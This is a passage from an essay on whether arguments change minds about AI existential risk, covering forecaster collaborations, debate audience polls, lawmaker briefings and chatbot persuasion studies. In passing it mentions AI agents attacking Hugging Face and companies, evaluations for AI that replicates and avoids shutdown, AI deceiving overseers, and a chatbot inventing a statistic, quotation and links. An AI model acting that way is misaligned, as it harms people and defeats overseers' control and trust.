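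Rosenberg and colleagues found much more support for the idea that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for concerned participants. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected physical abilities to matter and a long tail of tasks to keep needing people. They were also more confident that society would respond to danger, expected fewer AI systems to develop goals that might lead to extinction, and thought killing every human would remain difficult.

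The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

Some of the apparent disagreement might come from how the project defined existential catastrophe. It counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years. It did not count a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that he broadly agreed with the concerned group about very bad outcomes but put the chance of extinction perhaps five times lower. He also found the question about displacement confusing, because people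 might choose to follow AI advisers that served their interests. But the narrow definition can't explain most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts for the period before 2100. When the organisers asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

The last explanation was that the groups differed in their general worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

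### How informative a crux can be

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about events that people could check by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour each on four more detailed questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

Value of information measures how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their belief. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone whose credence in catastrophe is 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her credence will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her credence will rise to 29.7%. These figures fit together because

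0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

She can't expect the answer to move her in a particular direction, since if she did, she should already have moved. But she can expect to become less uncertain. A standard way to measure this uses entropy, which is zero when a person is sure of the answer and highest when they give it 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At 25%, her entropy is 0.811. Once she learns whether the event happened, it will be 0.335 or 0.878, for a probability-weighted average of 0.769. The expected reduction is 0.042, or about 5% of her initial uncertainty. An oracle who told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. In the matching example for a sceptic, an event with a 20% chance would raise a credence of 1% to 3.37%. If the event didn't happen, the credence would fall to 0.41%. The same calculation gives an expected reduction in uncertainty of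 about 9%. At least half the participants in each group had a question between 5% and 10% as informative as the oracle.

A dramatic event can have no value by this measure. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data repository for the project, a forecaster gives catastrophe a 3% chance and would still give it 3% if a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people, so she would learn nothing about existential risk from the attack.

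The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, whereas the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that surprising news would have changed the minds of these trusted peers, though some participants may simply follow their friends.

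### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the median pair, the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

This is less hopeless than it sounds, because most of it follows from how far apart the two sides are. If a person's forecasts are consistent, their credence can't be lower than the chance they give an event multiplied by their credence if it happens. So a sceptic at 0.1% who gives an event a 20% chance can't rise above 0.5% when it happens. For an event to take the same sceptic to 20%, they must give it at most a 0.5% chance. Any event that would transform a sceptic's view is therefore one they hardly expect, so it adds little to the average.

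The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if a single likely event would bring the two sides together, they would already disagree less. A crux can settle a large dispute only when people disagree strongly about whether the event will happen. Suppose both sides agreed that the risk was 30% if AI systems learned to reliably deceive their overseers, and nearly zero otherwise. One side could reach 25% by thinking such deception very likely, and the other could stay near zero by thinking it almost impossible. Learning whether it had happened would then settle their dispute. The participants found no such question for the years to 2030.

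The 5% figure is therefore an average over what the participants expected to happen. It doesn't measure how much a sceptic would move if something they thought very unlikely happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags, and chose not to focus their search on them.

### The crux about dangerous capabilities

That question was whether, before 2030, the evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find evidence that an AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of the capabilities those arguments predict would change their estimates. If METR found nothing, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

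The concerned group would become less worried if METR found nothing, so to be consistent they would have to become more worried if it found something. Both groups would then raise their estimates of the risk, and the gap in percentage points could even grow. Someone trying to persuade the sceptics might still be pleased, because the sceptics would have raised theirs.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 comes close to such a demonstration but doesn't clearly meet the question's wording. To meet it, an evaluator must find evidence that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and stay running when people try to stop it, which is more than escaping a test environment. The detailed criteria may be stricter still. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion was much harder than the rest for frontier models, which run on specialised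 hardware, because people would need a team of engineers to meet it.

The institute's panel forecasts from April and May 2026 don't show whether sceptics have responded to the attack, because they predate it and concern AI timelines rather than existential risk. Asking the eleven sceptics for their probabilities again would be the most direct test. Because they said in advance what would change their minds, they would find it harder to explain away a clear demonstration, and others couldn't as easily claim that an ambiguous one should have convinced them.

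### How adversarial collaborations end in other fields

Small shifts are common when researchers collaborate with their opponents. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said that people don't seem to change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

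None of the 29 scholars said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Some of this may be motivated reasoning, but many projects found that each theory held under different conditions, which gave neither side much reason to abandon its view. The scholars generally thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 said they would do it again, though nine would need the right circumstances. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. They also rely on people's memories of their earlier beliefs, whereas participants in the AI debate recorded their forecasts at the start and the end.

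Unlike the AI participants, most of these scholars could design an experiment and see the result within the project. Even then, opponents can struggle to find a test that matters to both. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that when every theory has to make a prediction, the agreed tests may concern only peripheral claims. People looking for cruxes about AI have the same difficulty, because they need a question that someone can answer by 2030, but much of their disagreement is about what happens after that.

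## Talks, debates and briefings measured on audiences

Scott Alexander did not take part in the 2022 tournament but lowered his estimate of the risk after reading about it. Onlookers have no public position to defend, and they usually far outnumber the debaters. A talk or debate might therefore be worth holding even if the speakers don't change their minds.

### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing and so may be well placed to understand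 human goals. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous poll of the event's audience. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room.

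The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because both medians are midpoints of ranges 20 points wide, and a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. A change from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3.

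| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing and moved up.)

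Newcomers changed their views the most, which fits the idea that some doubt comes from unfamiliarity. This is more encouraging than Field's reading test, where a short passage had no clear effect. But people rated their familiarity only after the event, and those impressed by the talk might well have decided that they had known little beforehand. That alone would produce some of the pattern.

We can learn very little from the row for experts. If two people move and either direction is equally likely, both will move down one time in four. The lack of upward moves isn't surprising either. If experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, a group of ten would contain no upward moves about one time in twelve. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments. That is possible, but these people were describing how well they knew the arguments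 for existential risk, so they weren't necessarily AI researchers. They also weren't noticeably more sceptical than the rest of the audience when they arrived.

A more serious problem is that most of the audience was already worried about AI. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their typical estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey. People's first estimates didn't significantly predict whether they would change them, which is mildly encouraging, but an audience like this can't show what happens to people who start at 1%.

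There was also no control group. News is unlikely to explain a change within an hour, so the main worry is a demand effect. People had just heard Soares argue for a high number, and they may have given the answer they thought he wanted when they saw the same question again. Anonymity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, but that figure only compares the share of upward moves with what a coin toss would produce, so it rules out luck but doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The paper acknowledges most of these limits.

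Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and rose most among those who knew little beforehand. Kestin and Soares treat this as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. It might equally be a warning sign, since spending an hour learning about a disputed subject isn't obviously a reason to feel surer about it.

### The Munk debate

Unlike the Harvard event, a June 2023 debate in the Canadian series Munk Debates included two speakers who were there to argue that the risk is negligible. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark supported it. Each speaker had six minutes to open, and after short rebuttals the four argued freely for about 40 minutes.

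At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system apparently broke down at the closing vote, and the organisers asked people to vote later by email. The video showed a result of 61% to 39%, which the organisers afterwards changed to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

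It is doubtful that this was a real change. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied to the email, or whether people who were annoyed or delighted by the evening were more likely to reply. Even if the replies were a random sample of a large audience, it would take about a thousand of them to distinguish a three-point fall from chance. Von Wendt suspected that the true swing was larger, because a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage looked almost like a tie. But that group was small, and nobody had counted their hands at the start.

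One reader of von Wendt's post concluded that the audience had largely not changed its mind, despite the 92%. The totals can't show that either, because a fall of three points could mean that 3% of people switched and nobody else did, or that 20% switched one way and 17% the other. The Harvard poll could separate these cases because it matched each person's two answers.

Von Wendt, who says he would have been among the 8%, suggested two reasons why his side had done badly. He thought Bengio and Tegmark's arguments were new to most listeners, whereas everyone has heard that people always fear new technology. He also thought Mitchell's flat rejection of the risk made LeCun look moderate. He calls this speculation, and the shift he was explaining may not have happened. Another reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the better points but moved slightly towards Bengio anyway, mainly because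 the other two had only said things the reader already knew and agreed with. This is reasonable, since listeners have already taken familiar arguments into account.

### What the audience was voting on

Two listeners could have agreed about everything that would happen and still voted differently. LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit there was a threat so that they could solve it. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark, compares this disagreement to the different ways people in a city think about fire. Most residents hardly consider a fire spreading from street to street a problem, because fire codes and the fire service prevent it, but the head of the fire service thinks about it all the time.

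All four speakers argued about timing, though the motion didn't mention a date. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to 20 years, citing language models as one reason. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in that time by a route other than language models, perhaps through his own research. Mitchell expected neither route to produce anything dangerous in the foreseeable future. Byrnes complains that Bengio came close to conceding that a distant danger isn't worth worrying about. He argues that if astronomers found a giant meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would dispute calling it an "existential threat".

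The speakers also kept moving from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it, though a person can believe in the risk and still oppose a particular policy. Byrnes, for example, puts the probability of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years above 10%, but at the time he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. A listener who disliked regulation might have voted against the motion for that reason alone.

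Mitchell made the distraction argument in both her opening and closing statements. Byrnes objects that it assumes the motion is false. If the risk has a probability above 10%, it deserves attention even if other problems suffer, and if the probability is vanishingly small, there is no need to bring up distraction. One commenter defended the argument with the example of a government that spends billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives. The example shows why priorities matter, but it doesn't help decide whether AI is a small problem or a large one.

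Byrnes thinks his main disagreement with LeCun is technical. LeCun believes he knows in outline how to build human-level AI that stays subservient, and Byrnes believes LeCun's design would produce systems that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. Byrnes expects that if LeCun changed his mind about this, LeCun would also drop some of his other arguments, such as his claim that good people's powerful AI will stop bad people's. That claim holds only if good people know how to build powerful AI that obeys them.

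He would start by questioning Mitchell's confidence. Thirty years ago deep learning was an obscure corner of AI, so he doesn't think anyone should be 99% confident about what the field can't do in the next thirty. He would also ask why she seems to want a mathematical model already tested against data. If astronomers saw alien ships approaching, nobody could produce such a model of the danger, but it would still be wrong to call the danger negligible, though Mitchell could reply that astronomers would at least be able to see the ships.

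These are one opponent's guesses about what LeCun and Mitchell believe, but if he is roughly right, a public debate was a bad place to settle either disagreement. The disagreement with LeCun depends on the details of a research proposal that few people in the audience could have assessed, and the one with Mitchell is about how to reason when data is scarce.

### Articles, videos and a chatbot

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of the risk, has run similar studies of articles and videos. *Paper summary* (2023) describes one in which the Observatory's Alexia Georgiadis tested media items on Americans and Dutch people. The Observatory asks participants to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, shows them an item, and asks again. It counts anyone who adds AI to the list, or moves it up, as converted.

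In a comment on Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025), someone involved in the research recalled that between 30% and 65% of participants typically converted, and that the rate had probably fallen over time. "Converted" is a strong word, because people who have just read that AI might kill everyone will naturally think of AI when asked to name three causes of extinction. Someone could list AI third and still give it a probability of 0.1%. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys. A reader of *Paper summary* warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

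The Existential Risk Observatory has used the same question since December 2022 to track awareness among people who haven't just seen one of its test articles or videos. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figure. With about 300 respondents, the margin of error is around five points either way. One article or video can get as many as two-thirds of people to mention AI minutes later, but after years of news coverage only about a quarter mention it unprompted. Perhaps most people never saw the coverage, or saw it and the effect wore off. To find out, researchers would have to give part of the sample an unrelated article and question everybody again a month or two later.

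*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how risky people thought AI was. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether people thought it would work. The first result is hard to interpret because people who were already worried about AI may have felt more fear and found the message more credible.

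Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained public mobilisation. They say that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives, and that nearer harms raise more concern. This advice is about mobilising the public and may not apply to changing beliefs, since a campaign about deepfakes could draw protesters without changing anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

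In October 2025, Mikhail Samin published a chatbot meant to automate his one-to-one conversations about AI. In those conversations, with people from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, he listens for the piece of the argument they are missing and then supplies it. Users can rate how helpful a chatbot reply was on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* reports 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, apparently out of 10.

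These ratings are very weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion, and nobody recorded what users believed beforehand. At least one zero came from a person who was already convinced, and some favourable responses came from AI safety researchers, who presumably had no doubts to overcome. Samin's main concern is that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't. In the discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user reported that the chatbot had invented a figure of 69%, a quotation to support it and several links. Samin replied that the chatbot rarely discusses surveys and had said clearly in the same conversation that most researchers don't consider extinction likely. Even so, a sceptic who caught an invented statistic would have good reason to distrust the rest. Controlled experiments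 in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI are a much better guide to what such conversations can do.

### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, asks the people it briefs to sign a statement rather than answer a survey. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Its longest-running campaign is in the United Kingdom. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to politicians in person. More than 100 politicians had signed the campaign's statement by then.

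*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the number of supporting politicians had reached 125 by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. Of these politicians, 93 sat at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The two writers put the conversion rate among politicians who weren't already supporters at about 48.5%. They relied largely on ControlAI's own figures, and they disclose that they belong to a group founded by some ControlAI staff.

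Signing the statement requires agreeing to less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority, which is true whatever the signer thinks of the risk. The next part says that specialised AI is useful and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and the last calls on the government to deliver binding regulation that it had already promised. A politician who gives extinction a 0.1% chance but worries about cyberattacks could sign all of this honestly. The statement doesn't include a probability for signers to endorse or fill in, and nobody asked them for one before the briefing.

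Signing still carries some political risk. Staff and MPs who saw a draft told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and politicians signed anyway. This is good evidence that many politicians now think the subject is respectable enough to be publicly associated with. That is closer to the second of the three outcomes, taking the question seriously, than to a change of credence.

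Some of the 125 signatories can't have signed because of anything they heard in a briefing. A rate of 48.5% across 160 meetings gives fewer than 80 signatures. The rest presumably came from politicians the rate leaves out, such as those who signed by email or before their meeting started. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce her to colleagues, and politicians found it easier to join people they trusted, so the 125 signatures probably represent far fewer than 125 independent judgements.

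*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* also compares the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which asks politicians to back a climate and nature bill, recruited 246 politicians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI recruited at about twice that rate, with around three people working on the campaign. This suggests that briefings are an efficient way to recruit supporters, but the two campaigns asked for different things, and we can't tell from either comparison group how many politicians changed their minds.

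Some politicians have gone further than signing. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. He later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, one of several such efforts on both sides of the Atlantic (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). That September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Asking one's own government for a ban is better evidence of conviction than agreeing that scientists have issued a warning, though it carries fairly little political risk because private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law.

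It is hard to say how much of this came from the briefings. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* links lawmakers' concern to events that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked real companies and an Anthropic researcher wrote that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. García Martínez herself mentions deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. ControlAI could have learned more by approaching a randomly chosen half of the politicians first and comparing what the two halves said in Parliament.

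Few of these politicians seem to have firmly dismissed the risk, and many had never encountered the subject. García Martínez says that a politician's party made little difference to how a meeting went, and that a background in computer science or experience with problems that require international cooperation, such as climate change, mattered more. One politician interrupted her halfway through to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The politician apparently didn't need more convincing, and García Martínez has since tried to explain the possible next steps earlier. The Oxford dissertation's finding about regulation is consistent with this.

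### The dismisser on stage and in the audience

Nobody polled LeCun and Mitchell after the Munk debate, but LeCun was still dismissing the risk in 2026, much as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict. Public events may have a better chance of persuading dismissive researchers in the audience, who can concede a point without anyone noticing. The Harvard sample offers little evidence about them, because only eight of its 89 people were faculty or academic researchers, and not all of those will have worked on AI.

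Whether the dismisser is there to answer matters more for the rest of the audience than whether he changes his mind. Listeners at Harvard, where no committed opponent spoke, moved towards the speaker's view. At the Munk debate, which had two opponents, the balance of opinion barely moved and may have shifted their way. The events were nearly three years apart and drew different crowds, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits the idea that onlookers respond to the arguments they hear, because the Munk audience heard good speakers on both sides. A campaigner who only wants to raise concern would do better to speak without an opponent. Someone who wants listeners to judge the risk well has reason to invite the dismisser, even if opinion then shifts less.

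## What persuasion studies outside AI show

Gates's interviews, the adversarial collaboration and the Harvard poll all lacked a control group. Researchers on other subjects have run experiments with one. Several deal with beliefs that psychologists long thought evidence could hardly change. Others involve scientists and officials, who are more like the people who dismiss existential risk from AI.

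### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a single statement. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who believed it. Some participants, chosen at random, then had a three-round conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory. The rest chatted with it about something unrelated. The model was given each person's reasons beforehand, so it could answer a specific claim, such as one about burning steel, instead of arguing against 9/11 theories in general. The average conversation lasted 8.4 minutes.

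Participants' belief in their conspiracy theory fell by about 20%. The fall was 16.8 points larger than the control group's in one experiment and 12.3 points larger in a second. In the first experiment, belief had not significantly recovered after 10 days or after two months. Even among people who thought fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, belief fell by about 11 points. It fell by only 5.8 points among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero.

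These exact figures may change slightly, but the main finding looks sound. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about problems with the paper's data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The archive they corrected that September, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still gives a reduction in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

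It is less clear how much this shows about human nature. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objects that the longings that attract people to such theories remain. The article also reports that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

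### Removing one ingredient at a time

Participants might have changed their minds because the evidence was good, but they might also have deferred to a machine they considered neutral, enjoyed having an attentive listener, or been overwhelmed by the amount of text. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts*, using two new experiments with 2,193 believers. In the first, each version of the conversation changed one feature of the original.

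| Version | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Instructions present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
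| Rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| Model has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard conversation. Even its effect of 3.8 points may be overstated, because this experiment had no control group. In the second experiment's control group, people who chatted about unrelated subjects such as cats and dogs lowered their belief by 1.4 points.

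The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and tested whether a conversation was needed. The standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, while a single message written for the individual, who could not reply, lowered it by 11.8. The researchers estimate that the message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to slightly over 100%. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests that people judge arguments poorly when they read alone. This result is some evidence against that, at least when the text answers the reader's own reasons.

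The other ingredients may still have some effect, despite the similar results in the table. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points or so, more than half of the standard effect. Announcing the intention to persuade, for example, might easily reduce the effect by two or three points. But the experiment is fairly strong evidence that none of neutrality, length or a friendly framing accounts for most of the result.

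The experiment also can't show how much citations, precise figures or sound logic each contributed, because it compares evidence as a whole with emotional appeals. When the model wasn't allowed to use evidence, it made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, against about 13 in the other versions. It used analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and 91% of its opening messages asked participants to think about the people the events had affected.

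### Rapport and tone

Gates and Hobbhahn both thought that friendliness and listening had helped in their conversations. The chatbot experiments suggest that these matter less to persuasion than they seem to at the time. Costello and colleagues used a language model to rate how much each opening message tried to build rapport. When the chatbot was instructed only to inform, it scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport than in the standard conversation but lowered belief by about as much. When it could not use evidence, its rapport score was the same as in the standard conversation, but the effect on belief mostly disappeared.

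Participants' explanations are consistent with this, though the comparison between versions is stronger evidence. Those whose views had shifted mostly cited facts and logic that addressed what they had said, and those whose views hadn't shifted often complained of thin evidence or bias.

The effect also doesn't seem to depend on deference to a machine. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 participants, Costello and colleagues found that believing the messages came from a human expert made little difference. In the earlier experiments, participants who distrusted AI moved less than those who trusted it, but someone well below average in trust still moved by nearly 11 points.

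Calling the exchange a debate changed what participants expected, but the model remained courteous throughout. Nobody tested contempt, so these results don't justify rudeness. The participants also conceded in private to a machine they would never meet again, while an AI researcher who concedes to a colleague may have to live with the consequences. And these people had already agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside a study, a friendly manner may determine whether the conversation happens, even if it adds little once the evidence has been presented.

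### Deep canvassing

A long-running series of field experiments on deep canvassing seems to point the other way. A canvasser talks to a voter at the door for about ten minutes, asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging, and tells a personal story. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this with 501 voters in Miami and reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that one conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

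Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) covers three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In one experiment, attitudes to immigrants didn't detectably change when canvassers offered only arguments, but improved and stayed improved for at least four months when they also exchanged stories without judging. Kalla and Broockman attribute the improvement to the non-judgemental exchange.

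The improvement was small, with an effect size (d) of 0.08, where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. The standard conversation in the second chatbot experiment had a d of 0.88, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the chatbot studies admitted only believers. Their first ratings were all in the upper half of the scale, and dividing by such a narrow spread inflates d. Dividing the same 13-point difference by the wider spread of ratings after the conversations in the first experiment would give a d of about 0.5. Deep canvassing also faced a harder test, because voters answered surveys weeks or months later, while chatbot participants repeated a rating minutes after the conversation.

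*Listen for a change?* (2025), a later experiment by Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat, tested listening and storytelling separately. Canvassers held video conversations about unauthorised immigrants with 1,485 people, and the experiment randomly varied whether the canvasser listened attentively and whether they told a persuasive story. The story reduced prejudice, and the reduction lasted at least five weeks. Attentive listening made people like the canvasser more but didn't make the conversation more persuasive.

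The findings of both research programmes can be right because one programme changed beliefs about what happened, such as whether the moon landing was faked, and the other changed attitudes to groups such as immigrants. Those attitudes are partly feelings, and a statistic may not be relevant to them. Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about AI risk are mostly about causal claims and forecasts, so credence in existential risk looks more like the kind of belief that evidence shifts. Deep canvassing may be a better model for a researcher who mainly objects to the people who worry about AI, whom he considers a cult or a lobby. Hearing why a respected colleague became worried might soften that objection without changing his estimate of the risk.

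### Whether arguing backfires

Campaigners sometimes avoid arguing with dismissers for fear of making them more stubborn. That fear comes largely from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler showed people a mock news article about Iraq. Some versions included a correction saying that the country had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that the weapons had existed. This became known as the backfire effect.

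Later researchers mostly failed to find the backfire effect. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues on which a backfire seemed likely, but no correction produced one. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes the same change in the wider literature. Older studies cast doubt on whether facts could shift political attitudes, but in newer ones people usually move towards the evidence. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* extends this to beliefs tied to identity. Among 1,224 believers, a factual conversation weakened the belief and also improved opinions of Jews among participants who had started out hostile to them.

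Corrections can still fail. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that retractions sometimes backfire when people are distracted or overloaded, and that a false claim often keeps influencing people's reasoning after they have accepted the correction. Many people are also not persuaded. In the versions of the first *Just the Facts* experiment that used evidence, about 45% of those who explained their reaction had kept the same rating or raised it.

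Strandberg and colleagues' work raised a related worry, that asking people to justify a view might harden it. Costello and colleagues had some participants rate their belief in a theory before writing out their evidence for it, and others afterwards. The average rating was 82.5 for those who rated first and 80.5 for those who wrote first, so writing out the case didn't noticeably strengthen belief.

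An unsuccessful argument therefore probably leaves a dismisser's views about the same. It can do other harm, such as giving the person who makes it a reputation for pestering people, which none of these experiments measured.

### Psychologists and failed replications

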